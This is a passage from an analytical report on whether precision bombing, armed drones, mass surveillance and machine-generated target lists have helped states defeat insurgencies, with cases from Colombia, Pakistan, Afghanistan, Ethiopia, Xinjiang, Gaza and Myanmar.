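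In the American wars, whether leaders thought the fighting was worthwhile seems to have mattered more than the cost of countering cheap bombs. The US counter-bomb agency's $2.8 billion budget for 2011 was about 0.4 percent of the country's military spending that year. When the United States left Afghanistan in 2021, it had been losing only about 20 soldiers a year there for several years. It could have kept paying for the war, but its leaders decided that the war was not worth it.

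Either side can also run out of weapons before it runs out of money. Saudi Arabia still had plenty of money when its interceptors ran low, and US commanders worried that the missiles they fired over the Red Sea would take years to replace and might be needed against China. Among the armed groups, the mujahideen could use Stingers against aircraft only while the United States supplied them, and the Houthis depended on Iran for their best drones and missiles. A favorable cost ratio lets a weak force hold out longer, provided someone keeps supplying the weapon. It helps least against a ruler fighting for survival at home, because such a ruler will spend almost anything.

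## Have precision bombs and armed drones defeated insurgencies?

Precision bombs and armed drones have helped several states weaken insurgencies, but in the best-known cases they did not win the war by themselves. A guided bomb steers itself to a chosen point, so a state that knows where a camp is can usually hit it. An armed drone can also help find targets, because it can watch one place for many hours before it fires. If the state can find the guerrillas, both weapons let it replace area fire with aimed fire. In Deitchman's model, that change helped more than extra firepower.

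### Colombia's campaign against the FARC

The FARC, a Marxist guerrilla army, began fighting the Colombian state in 1964. By the late 1990s it was overrunning army bases, and at its peak around 2002 it had close to 20,000 fighters. The government then enlarged its army, bought helicopters with American help and pushed the FARC away from the main cities and roads. By 2008 the group had lost roughly half its fighters.

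The FARC's commanders were still safe in the jungle, where they could usually scatter before ordinary bombs hit them. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that the CIA had given Colombia guidance kits, which cost about $30,000 each and turned ordinary bombs into precision weapons. American agencies also helped intercept the group's communications. At first the United States kept control of a code that the bombs needed, so it could have stopped Colombia from using them.

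In March 2008 Colombian aircraft bombed a camp just inside Ecuador and killed Raúl Reyes, a member of the FARC's ruling body. Troops then crossed the border and took his computers, which held years of messages. Another raid killed the group's best-known military commander, Jorge Briceño, in September 2010. In November 2011 aircraft bombed the camp of the FARC's overall leader, Alfonso Cano, who escaped the bombs but died hours later in a gunfight with soldiers. The Washington Post counted at least two dozen FARC leaders killed in such operations.

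Surviving FARC commanders cut back their use of radios and phones, moved often and kept their camps small, which made it hard to gather hundreds of fighters for an attack. Around 3,000 members deserted in 2008 alone. But the group's attacks rose again after 2008 as it turned to small units and landmines.

Secret talks between the FARC and the government began in early 2012, a few months after Cano's death. But Cano had already been exchanging messages with the government about talks, and the group had lost most of its territory before the guided bombs arrived, so the timing alone doesn't show that the bombing led the FARC to negotiate. The bombing probably mattered most by convincing the leaders that waiting would not improve their position and might get them killed.

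In return for stopping, they still got a 2016 peace agreement that promised land reform, reduced sentences and ten guaranteed seats in Congress for two terms, so Lyall and Wilson would probably call the result a draw. About 7,000 fighters gave up their weapons. Others refused, and some of their successors now fly armed drones. The state has continued to bomb such groups without always knowing who is in their camps. A 2019 raid killed at least seven minors, and the defence minister resigned when this became public.

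### What did American drones do in Pakistan?

The United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, starting in 2004. Nearly all hit the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a mountainous region of about three million people on the Afghan border that the Pakistani state barely governed. The main targets were al-Qaeda, the Pakistani Taliban and the Haqqani network, which fought in Afghanistan. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the strikes, largely because they measured different things.

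In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), Johnston and Sarbahi compared weeks with and without drone strikes in each of the region's seven districts from January 2007 to September 2011. Cloud, a shortage of drones or an official's schedule could delay a strike by a week, so they treat the exact timing as close to random. The districts had 0.88 militant attacks a week on average, and 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike. Attacks did not clearly increase elsewhere within 150 kilometres. But Johnston and Sarbahi found no firm effect beyond the week of the strike, so some militants may only have postponed their attacks.

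*Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (Mir and Moore, 2019) estimates the effect of the whole programme instead of single strikes. Pakistan let American drones fly over only part of the region, so Mir and Moore could compare how violence changed inside and outside that part. They found that the programme reduced insurgent attacks there by 9 to 13 a month, from about 21 a month in the year before it began. The strikes did too little damage to explain the drop. Much of it came from fear of the next strike, which led militants to avoid travelling and using phones, and to suspect one another of spying.

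*The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* summarises Mir's wider research, partly published in 2018. After the United States greatly increased its surveillance in 2008, al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban lost bases and split into factions. Mid-level members told Mir about desertions and a shortage of fighters rather than a stream of angry recruits, and the groups feared that those who did volunteer were spies. This is evidence that harming civilians does not always strengthen an insurgency, although bombing seems to have done so in South Vietnam. But interviews with a few survivors cannot show how many people joined a group elsewhere.

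In *The Wane of Command*, Rigterink (2020) compared armed groups' attacks worldwide after drone strikes that killed a leader with their attacks after strikes that missed. A strike often misses because the leader has just left the building or survives his wounds, so whether he dies is largely a matter of luck. The study covered 15 hits and 30 misses between 2004 and 2015. Groups made more attacks after a hit than after a miss, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the next six months, when it ranged from 48 to 70 percent.

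Rigterink's explanation is that new leaders lose control of their followers. A new leader who is afraid of drones will avoid meetings and phone calls, and ordinary members tend to want more violence than leaders do. After a hit, groups carried out more attacks on civilians and more unclaimed attacks, and fought among themselves more. Strikes that killed civilians did not lead to more attacks. Fifteen hits is a small sample, and they came on average about two years later than the misses, although Rigterink adjusted for changes over time.

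Rigterink's result is compatible with Mir and Moore's because a missed strike also frightens a group. Suppose a group would carry out 20 attacks a month with no drones overhead, 10 after a drone missed its leader, and 15 after a drone killed him. The drone programme would have reduced violence in both cases, but by less when it killed the leader.

### Fewer attacks nearby, more elsewhere

Saeed and Spagat, in *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, point out that the favourable studies looked for reactions only near the strikes. Their own study covers suicide bombings across all of Pakistan from July 2008 to the end of 2016. Like Kocher and colleagues in their study of Vietnam, they used instrumental variables, namely cloud, rain and the closure of an American drone base, all of which made strikes harder. They estimate that each strike led to at least one suicide bombing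 within a month, usually within 400 kilometres, and that strikes accounted for 27 to 33 percent of all suicide bombings in the period.

Mahmood and Jetter (2023), in *Gone with the wind*, reached a similar conclusion using windy days, when drones fly less. They blame the strikes for up to 19 percent of terrorist attacks in Pakistan from 2006 to 2016. Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on “Gone with the Wind”*, reproduced the results but found a serious weakness. The link between wind and strikes disappeared once they allowed for differences between years. Less windy years had more strikes, but other things that changed from year to year could also have affected the number of attacks. Saeed and Spagat's use of a base closure raises a similar worry, because the base closed only once and other things in Pakistan may have changed at about the same time.

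The evidence that drones reduced attacks under their flight paths is therefore stronger than the evidence that they increased attacks elsewhere, but both effects are plausible. Drones restrict movement only where they fly, and these groups had members in many parts of Pakistan. A cell in a distant city could still retaliate, perhaps more freely if its leaders were in hiding. Militants could also leave, as Osama bin Laden advised in a 2010 letter that Johnston and Sarbahi quote. He told his followers to move to Kunar, an Afghan province where mountains and trees would hide them.

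The local effect also seems to depend on continued strikes. Modern War Institute's *Do Targeted Strikes Work?* says that attacks drop for one to four weeks and that prolonging the drop takes constant surveillance and repeated strikes. *Analyzing the Impacts of Targeted Killing*, which reviews the wider evidence, concludes that killing al-Qaeda's leaders did not reduce the number of its attacks worldwide.

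Mir thinks the campaign worked in Pakistan partly because the country's intelligence service helped find targets and its army could exploit the damage. The army's largest offensive in the region began in June 2014, and militant violence in Pakistan fell a great deal over the next few years. But many of the Pakistani Taliban escaped into Afghanistan, where they regrouped.

### The Taliban's victory in Afghanistan

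The Afghan Taliban survived a much heavier air campaign than the one in Pakistan, although they had few weapons that could reach a jet or a large drone. A US drone killed their leader, Akhtar Mansour, in May 2016, and the group named a successor within days. The share of districts under the Afghan government's control or influence fell from 72 percent in late 2015 to 54 percent in late 2018. In 2019, American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in Afghanistan, the most in at least a decade, according to the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction.

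Air strikes did help the Afghan government keep the cities. Taliban fighters had to gather in the open to attack a city and stay there to hold it, which made them easier to hit from the air. After they took Kunduz in 2015, Afghan troops with American air support drove them out within about two weeks. In the countryside, they could govern villages, collect taxes and settle disputes without presenting an obvious target.

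In February 2020 the United States agreed to withdraw its troops from Afghanistan. It carried out only 1,631 air strikes that year, and nearly half of them came before the agreement. When the last troops began to leave in May 2021, the Taliban captured rural districts and surrounded isolated outposts, many of which surrendered in return for safe passage. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August, and the Taliban entered Kabul nine days later.

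The Afghan government had its own aircraft and guided bombs throughout, but the foreign contractors who maintained most of the aircraft left with the foreign troops. The Taliban also murdered several off-duty pilots. On paper the government had about 300,000 soldiers and police, but some existed only on the payroll. Many of the rest had gone unpaid or run short of food and ammunition, and few wanted to die for a government they expected to lose.

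American air strikes might have kept the Kabul government in power for years more. That would have contained the insurgency without defeating it, and civilian deaths would have kept mounting. Before the government collapsed, Mir warned that it was so weak that it would struggle to hold territory even if strikes badly damaged its enemies. The Taliban's victory also helped undo some of Pakistan's earlier success, because the Pakistani Taliban now had a friendlier government across the border, and attacks in Pakistan rose sharply.

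### Did drones save the Ethiopian government?

Ethiopia is a stronger case for drones because a government facing an advancing army used them and survived. War broke out in November 2020 between the federal government and the rulers of Tigray. The Tigrayans lost their capital, Mekelle, retook it in June 2021 and then marched south. By November they were within 200 kilometres of Addis Ababa, according to *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa’s Armed Conflicts* (Allen, 2025). The government used armed drones from the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Iran and China in its counteroffensive, and in December the Tigrayans retreated to Tigray.

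The Tigrayans' leaders blamed their defeat on drones, though this was also a convenient explanation. Their forces depended on trucks using a few roads, mainly a single paved one, which drones could patrol for hours, attacking whatever moved. The Tigrayans had no drones and little air defence. A few dozen drones could make it very difficult to bring up fuel and ammunition, though they could not have destroyed an army of that size.

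The Tigrayans were also under growing pressure from other directions. The government had recruited large numbers of volunteers and regional militiamen, and its ground forces were attacking too. The Tigrayans had also failed to cut the road that links the capital to the port of Djibouti. *The Myth of the Gamechanger* (Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, 2025), a policy brief from the German research institute SWP, accepts that drones may have tipped the balance, but mainly because the Tigrayans were fighting as a conventional army on fairly flat ground, with overstretched supply lines. Drones probably turned a difficult advance into a retreat, though without the ground offensive the Tigrayans might have stopped and dug in.

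The Ethiopian government ordered its army to stop at Tigray's border rather than follow the Tigrayan forces home. In Kurtz and colleagues' view, it did so because it knew that drones would not work as well against guerrillas in the mountains. The drone strikes continued, and one in January 2022 killed more than 50 people at a camp for displaced families. When full-scale war resumed that August, large Ethiopian and Eritrean ground forces did most of the fighting. The Tigrayans agreed to a peace deal in November and promised to disarm.

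They disarmed only in part, and the deal left unclear who would govern the western districts that neighbouring Amhara also claims. In late January 2026, federal and Tigrayan forces fought again in one of those districts, Tselemti. Within days drones struck trucks in Tigray, killing at least one person, according to a Tigrayan official. In Amhara, militias that had helped the government against Tigray rebelled in 2023. Drones have hit their fighters when they gathered in the open, but the rebellion has continued.

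### Three conditions that favour drones

Kurtz and colleagues argue that large armed drones give a government a major advantage only if its opponents lack drones and air defences, fight in the open and have little cover. They tested this idea on three other African wars.

| Country | Access to drones and defences | Type of fighting | Terrain | Effect of drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | Government far ahead | Guerrilla war | Open north, more cover in the centre | Hurt separatists in the north, little effect on jihadists |
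| Chad | Government only | Rebel columns from abroad | Open desert | Probably deterred attacks |
| Sudan | Both sides, with the army ahead | Regular war with front lines | Cities and open country | Helped the army retake cities |

*Summarised from Kurtz and colleagues, whose brief appeared in March 2025.*

Mali received its first Turkish drones in late 2022. Its army made 48 drone strikes in the year to September 2024, more than twice as many as in the year before. About three in four strikes since the drone campaign began had hit the north. Over the two years, the army reported killing only one high-value target, and about 60 percent of the people killed or wounded in the strikes were reportedly civilians. The jihadists had already learned to avoid aircraft during a decade of French operations, which killed many of their commanders without stopping their growth. In September 2025 the largest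 jihadist coalition, JNIM, began attacking fuel convoys to the capital, Bamako, and the resulting fuel shortage forced the country's schools to close for two weeks.

Chad seems to meet all three conditions. Its rebels have lacked bases inside the country for two decades, so they cross hundreds of kilometres of desert in trucks to attack the capital. They reached it in 2006 and 2008, but French jets destroyed much of a column in 2019. The government bought Turkish drones in 2023, struck rebel bases in Libya and then told French forces to leave. But no large column has faced the drones. The rebels had also lost their foreign sponsors, and a Libyan commander was attacking and arresting them, so they might have stayed away even without the drones.

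In Sudan, the army is fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that once served the state and now also has drones from foreign backers. The army made 373 recorded drone strikes and the RSF made 31, and the RSF's leader admitted that Iranian drones had helped defeat his troops in Wad Madani in January 2025. But the army's drones, based near Khartoum, lacked the range to protect the west, and the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, in October 2025.

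### Why African states with drones rarely win

In allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* (2025), Brendon Cannon, who studied drones in African wars with Ash Rossiter, emphasizes their practical limits. He puts the range of Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 at about 300 kilometres, while Kurtz and colleagues put it at half that. Either range is short for a region as large as the Sahel. In 2022 Ethiopia had to move its TB2s about 300 kilometres north to reach targets in Tigray. Dust and cloud can also block a drone's cameras, and flying lower to see better brings it within range of small arms.

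Drones' results also depend on crews and maintenance. Burkina Faso lost one of its five TB2 drones in a crash in 2023. That year a Nigerian drone strike killed about 85 civilians, reportedly because someone gave the wrong map reference.

Cannon thinks drones are most useful in low-intensity irregular wars, for killing particular people and hitting supply convoys, and far less decisive against massed troops. Kurtz and colleagues expect drones to do better in regular wars, where troops and vehicles are easier to see. The disagreement is partly about what counts as useful. A drone can kill a guerrilla commander without changing the war, and a TB2 drone carries at most four missiles, so it cannot stop an army by firepower alone.

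The Tigrayan retreat fits Kurtz and colleagues' view better, though it also supports Cannon's point about convoys. Attacks on supplies threaten a large advancing army more than a guerrilla band, as they did on the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

### What the successes share

In the cases where air power helped most, the state could locate its targets, its opponents could do little to stop the aircraft, and troops on the ground took advantage of the strikes. Colombian intelligence found commanders through their communications, and soldiers entered the camps after the bombing. Ethiopia's enemies were on a road, and its army advanced as they withdrew. The Pakistani army moved into North Waziristan after years of American strikes.

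The failures suggest that none of these advantages can easily replace another. In Afghanistan, the insurgents had almost no defence against aircraft and sometimes fought in the open, but the government's troops stopped fighting. Mali's army has troops and faces little air defence, but the jihadists rarely gather where it can see them. Sudan's army had visible targets and a large ground force, but its enemy also had powerful foreign suppliers.

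A state can improve its chances by training its soldiers and paying them on time, but it has less control over whether its opponents stay exposed to air strikes. Guerrillas can abandon convoys and large camps, as the jihadists in Mali did, although this makes it harder for them to take a capital. Governments may also lose their near-monopoly on air power. According to Allen, armed groups in nine African countries had used military drones by early 2025.

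## Can surveillance and machine-generated targets find fighters hidden among civilians?

Surveillance can help a state find fighters who live among civilians. But fighters are usually a small minority, so software that scans a whole population will flag mostly civilians unless it very rarely mistakes a civilian for a fighter.

In a hypothetical district with 100,000 adults, 1,000 are fighters. Software scores everyone using phone records and other data. It flags 90 percent of the fighters, or 900 people. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 99,000 civilians, or 4,950 people. Only about 15 percent of the 5,850 people on the list are fighters.

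| Civilians wrongly flagged | Civilians on the list | Fighters on the list | Share of the list that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,950 | 900 | 15% |
| 1% | 990 | 900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 900 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 900 | 99% |

*Calculated for 1,000 fighters among 100,000 adults.*

If p is the fighters' share of the population, c the share of fighters flagged and f the share of civilians flagged, then fighters make up pc / (pc + (1 − p)f) of the list. For the list to be 90 percent fighters, f has to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent. Flagging more fighters hardly helps, because if the software flagged all 1,000 of them and still flagged 5 percent of civilians, fighters would make up only 17 percent of the list.

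Narrowing the search helps much more. Suppose tips from villagers pointed to a group of 2,000 adults that included 200 fighters. The original software would flag 180 fighters and 90 civilians, so two thirds of the people it flagged would be fighters. This is one reason informants, who are central to the information theory of insurgency, may still matter to an army with very good software.

Targeting software usually gives each person a score, and someone has to decide how high a score puts a person on the target list. A strict cutoff might list 500 fighters and 50 civilians. Lowering it might add 400 fighters and 4,900 civilians, so only about one in 13 of the added names would be a fighter.

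These errors do more harm when an air force bombs the people on the list than when police question them, because police can release anyone who turns out to be a civilian.

### Phones and informants in Iraq

The best evidence that information technology helps a state against insurgents comes from mobile phones in Iraq. Less than a tenth of Iraqis lived in areas with coverage at the start of 2004, but the network then grew quickly. Shapiro and Weidmann (2015), in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, matched 2,416 phone towers with about 169,000 insurgent attacks that took place over the next five years.

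They compared towers that brought coverage to new areas with towers that only added capacity where phones already worked. In the four months after a tower was switched on, attacks fell by about 40 percent of their average level where it brought new coverage, but not where it only added capacity. This suggests the drop didn't occur just because phone companies were good at predicting where violence would decline, since attacks should then have fallen around both kinds of tower. Attacks also fell in a ring just outside the new coverage areas, so insurgents don't seem to have just moved their attacks nearby. They may have changed their methods, since mortar attacks, which they could launch from a distance, rose in some versions of the analysis.

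Phones could have helped the state by letting people report insurgents privately or by letting the military track and listen to insurgents. Shapiro and Weidmann think tips mattered more. Tracking should mainly have helped soldiers catch senior insurgents who operated across a whole district, but attacks declined close to the new towers. The effect was also largest in Sunni areas, where informing had been most dangerous. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because the records of tips and intercepts are secret. Across whole districts, a typical increase in towers cut attacks by only about 10 percent, and the effect faded after about two months.

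Insurgents disagreed about whether phones helped or hurt them. In Iraq they attacked water and electricity networks but spared the phone network, and threatened companies that were slow to build towers. The Taliban ordered towers switched off at night and destroyed some of them. Shapiro and Siegel report in *Coordination and security* that rebels in India also attacked phone networks, and point out that phones help rebels coordinate as well as helping civilians inform on them. If the results from Iraq are right, the insurgents there misjudged which effect was stronger.

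Phones may help rebels more where the government is weak. A study of Africa found that new phone coverage slightly raised the chance of a violent event in the following year. Shapiro and Weidmann suggest that many African governments could not act on the information they received. They also warn that phones make violence more likely to be reported, which would make the increase look larger than it was.

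### Surveillance and mass detention in Xinjiang

Many people in Iraq chose to inform, whereas the Chinese state collected information on nearly everyone in Xinjiang, a north-western region that is home to more than 11 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. Police gathered DNA, fingerprints and iris scans, searched phones, and put cameras and checkpoints across the towns. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a computer system, combined these records and flagged people for investigation, sometimes for reasons as ordinary as travelling abroad or no longer using a smartphone.

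According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention, so about two thirds of those flagged were detained. Researchers estimate that the camps held a million people or more at their height. The Chinese government called them vocational training centres and said in 2019 that all the trainees had graduated, but courts had also given many people long prison sentences. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

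China says that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since the start of 2017. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but they know of no large attack since then. The surveillance platform and the mass detentions began within about a year of each other, so one cannot tell from the timing which of them suppressed the violence. Reported attacks had also become less frequent before the mass detentions began.

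Detention probably contributed more than surveillance. A government willing to lock up everyone on a list does not need the list to be accurate. In the district with 1,000 fighters, it could remove 900 of them by detaining 5,850 people, if it did not care that 4,950 of the detainees were innocent. Britain confined huge numbers of people in Malaya and Kenya in the 1950s and defeated the insurgencies there without computers. The campaign in Xinjiang also took a huge amount of human labour, with tens of thousands of new police and about a million officials who visited or stayed in people's homes.

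Surveillance still made the repression more thorough. Officials used it to get names to act on, limit people's movements and keep watching those the state had released. Surveillance may matter even more now, since a government that can track former detainees has less need to keep them locked up.

Xinjiang is a poor test of whether surveillance can defeat an established insurgency. Militants there had carried out deadly attacks with knives, vehicles and crude bombs, but they held no territory and had no large armed force, and the state controlled every town before the campaign started. Xinjiang is better evidence that a strong state can prevent an insurgency from forming, which may be more worrying for a disempowered population.

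### What Lavender and the Gospel reportedly do

Israel had watched Gaza closely for years but could not detain its population, because Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group, governed the territory and had an armed wing of about 30,000 fighters. The surveillance did not prevent the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023, which killed around 1,200 people. The attackers also took about 250 hostages. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and then a ground invasion.

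Israeli forces used targeting software called the Gospel, which proposes buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said it had produced 100 targets a day during the May 2021 war, whereas analysts had once produced about 50 a year. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December.

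+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew news site Local Call, described a second system, Lavender, which marks people. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the reporters how it worked. Engineers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled those members. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when a marked person entered their family home.

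About two weeks into the war, analysts reportedly checked several hundred of the names Lavender produced by hand and found that 90 percent were linked to Hamas. Commanders then let officers treat its output almost as an order. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

If 90 percent of the 37,000 names were right, 3,700 were wrong. Gaza had roughly 1.2 million adults, so Lavender would have wrongly flagged only about 0.3 percent of those who were not militants. This low error rate could produce a list that was 90 percent right because around 3 percent of Gaza's adults were fighters, a higher share than in the imaginary district.

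The real list was probably worse. The check measured links to Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and civil services, and one source said the training data had included civil defence workers. The officers also described lowering the cutoff when they ran short of targets, which would have added names less likely to be right. The war may have made civilians look more suspicious, too. A book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit listed frequent changes of phone or address as possible signs of a militant, and within weeks most people in Gaza had fled their homes. A target's phone could also pass to a son or brother, who might then be killed instead.

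### What outsiders can confirm

The Israeli military denies much of this account. Its statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The military said it did not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

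Part of this denial is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the military's data science centre described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the military had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. But he also said people made the final decisions, and the lecture cannot show how carefully officers checked names after October 2023.

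The Israeli military does not appear to dispute that it used software to produce targets on a large scale, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out. Nobody outside the military has been able to test the reported error rate or count how many strikes began with Lavender. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems, but judges that the software served speed more than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and rough approximations. The military had not answered the organisation's detailed questions, according to an accompanying statement, *Gaza: Israeli Military's Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm*.

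Better evidence exists about the overall result. A 2025 press investigation, *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, obtained figures from an internal Israeli list of militants, which recorded about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead by May of that year. Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. If everyone else killed was a civilian, civilians made up about 83 percent of the dead.

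That share is uncertain. The list may have missed fighters whom the military never identified, and Israel has publicly claimed to have killed about twice as many. The ministry's count left out many bodies under the rubble. The figure also includes people who died in ground fighting, in strikes on buildings and beside a correctly identified fighter, so even if it is right, it does not measure Lavender's error rate.

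### Hamas and Hezbollah in late 2026

A ceasefire stopped most of the fighting in Gaza in October 2025, but Hamas still had not disarmed at the end of November 2026. In July it had agreed to a 15-point plan to give up its weapons and hand over power to a Palestinian administration. Ravid's *Under pressure from U.S., Israel approves Gaza peace force deployment* (2026) reported that disarmament under the plan would begin only after a two-week halt to all attacks, which Israel had refused. Israel was still carrying out daily strikes. On 29 November its cabinet approved the first deployment of an international force, though with a narrower mandate than the United Nations had authorised, according to Reuters' *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza* (2026).

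Hamas was much weaker than in 2023 and had lost most of its senior leaders. According to Israeli officials cited in *What's behind Hamas's threat, and can it strike Israel?* (Eichner and Ben Kimon, 2026), it could raid bases or abduct soldiers but could not repeat the October 7 attack on the same scale. But it had survived politically. *Hamas survived Israel's military assault* (Crissy and Halabi, 2026) reported in August that it was still recruiting, paying salaries and collecting taxes.

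After three years of war and surveillance, Israeli estimates of how many fighters Hamas had left differed by a factor of three or more. *Israel has contained Hamas* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) put the number at about 8,000 in June. In September an Israeli television channel estimated 25,000 to 30,000 armed members, according to The Yeshiva World's *HAMAS REARMING*. The two figures may use different definitions of a fighter, but the gap suggests that the problem of identifying fighters remained unsolved.

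In Lebanon, Israel fought Hezbollah, a Shia armed group and political party with Iranian support. Israel's most damaging attacks relied on years of intelligence work. In September 2024 Israeli agents set off explosives hidden in thousands of the group's pagers, and ten days later an air strike killed its leader, Hassan Nasrallah. Israel also bombed quickly, hitting more than 1,000 targets and killing over 500 people on 23 September alone. Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire that November and soon lost its main supply route when rebels overthrew its ally in Syria.

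Hezbollah could fight again when war resumed in March 2026. Under an agreement of 26 June, the group was to disarm and Israel was to withdraw gradually, but in late November Israel still had troops in southern Lebanon and was still bombing, according to Xinhua's *Israel strikes "dozens" Hezbollah rockets, launchers in S. Lebanon* (2026). The Lebanese journalist Lara al-Hashem wrote in *Was the 27 November Agreement Buried?* (2026) that Hezbollah rejected the new agreement as humiliating and wanted to return to the 2024 terms. Naharnet reported in *Israel says struck Hezbollah weapons site in east Lebanon* (2026) that in November Israel struck a former missile factory it had already bombed several times, saying that Hezbollah members had returned to it.

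Fast target production probably helped Israel destroy more of Hamas's forces and buildings in the first months of the war, but the case that it changed the political outcome is much weaker. Israel had complete control of the air and a far larger army, so it would have done enormous damage with any method of choosing targets. Most of the people Lavender marked were junior members, whom Hamas could replace. In January 2025 Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. The recruits were presumably less experienced, and some may have joined for the pay, but the estimate fits Kress and Szechtman's model, in which harming civilians produces new recruits.

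### Does better software spare civilians?

The Israeli military said the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment while reducing civilian casualties. One officer who used Lavender said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Human judgment is a fair standard for comparison, since angry or frightened soldiers make terrible mistakes too.

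*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues more broadly that autonomous weapons can make war less brutal, and that the laws of war restrict how armies use weapons more than which weapons they use. Its best examples are tanks, radars and soldiers in uniform, which machines can recognise by their appearance or signals. It acknowledges that fighters in civil wars are often hard to tell from civilians. Recognising a tank in an image is a very different task from inferring from a man's phone records that he belongs to an armed group, and a system's success with tanks is little evidence that it can identify such fighters.

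Critics answer that faster software leads to more strikes. Civilian deaths depend on the number of strikes as well as the deaths per strike. If software halved civilian deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

The evidence from Gaza supports the critics. The commander who wrote about target machines had complained that human analysts were a "bottleneck", and the officers described superiors shouting for more targets when the existing ones ran out. A shortage of targets had been one of the limits on bombing, and software removed it. But Israeli leaders wanted a much larger war after October 7 and might have bombed just as heavily with worse information, so this doesn't prove that the software caused the scale of the campaign.

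The rules for each strike probably mattered more than the software's accuracy. +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers could accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant, and that they often bombed such militants at home at night and preferred to use cheaper unguided bombs on them. The military replied that it assesses each strike individually and that most of its bombs were guided.

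Suppose an air force has a list of 100 suspected fighters and bombs each of them at home, and each strike also kills three relatives who are not fighters. If 10 percent of the people on the list are not fighters either, 310 civilians die. With a perfect list, 300 would still die. Waiting until the suspects had left home would spare far more civilians than correcting the list, but it would take longer and the air force would have to give up some targets.

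## Can armed groups build air power of their own?

Cheap commercial drones have let armed groups bomb soldiers inside fortified positions, which few of them could do before. But the drones cannot stop a state's jets from flying overhead.

Myanmar is the most important test, because much of its population rose against an army that had jets, helicopters and seventy years of experience fighting rebels. In Mali, separatists and jihadists faced a weaker army that relied on Russian troops and Turkish drones. Drones helped armed groups capture towns in both countries. Myanmar's army then adopted the same kind of drone and won back some of the towns.

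### Myanmar's uprising, 2021–22

On 1 February 2021, Myanmar's military overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi. Its forces killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. Many young protesters then left the cities and formed armed groups called People's Defence Forces (PDFs). Some PDFs allied with ethnic armies that had fought the state in the borderlands for decades.

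*How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) puts the military's strength at 350,000. Other estimates are much lower. Ye Myo Hein, then a researcher at the United States Institute of Peace, estimated in 2023 that it had about 150,000 personnel, including around 70,000 combat soldiers. At either size, the military was far better armed than its opponents and had the country's oil and gas revenue to spend.

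The new groups were very short of guns and ammunition. They started with roadside bombs and soon added drones. People in Myanmar already used Chinese drones for farming, and more were fairly easy to bring across the Thai and Chinese borders. *The war from the sky* (2025), a report by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, dates the resistance's first drone attack to December 2021. It took place in Sagaing, a central region with little modern history of insurgency.

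In Arnold's account, roadside bombs caused most of the casualties that the resistance inflicted in these years, more than drones did. But a drone can reach soldiers inside a checkpoint or a base, while a roadside bomb works only if they come past it. Videos of drone attacks also brought in donations and encouraged other people to fight. By late 2022 the army was leaving some rural areas and gathering in fortified towns and along the main roads. Arnold thinks that by mid-2023 the army had missed its chance to break the uprising.

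Arnold argues that drones helped Myanmar's resistance survive the early stage at which many uprisings collapse. An earlier revolt in Myanmar provides a rough comparison. After the military crushed the protests of 1988, thousands of students fled to the borderlands and took up arms, but they never seriously threatened the government. They had no drones, but they also had no internet through which to raise money, and their revolt did not spread across the central plains, so the comparison supports Arnold's argument only weakly.

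### Operation 1027

The PDFs could harass the army's bases but rarely capture them. They had few mortars and no common command. The National Unity Government, which opponents of the coup had formed, could not combine the PDFs' small local units into larger ones.

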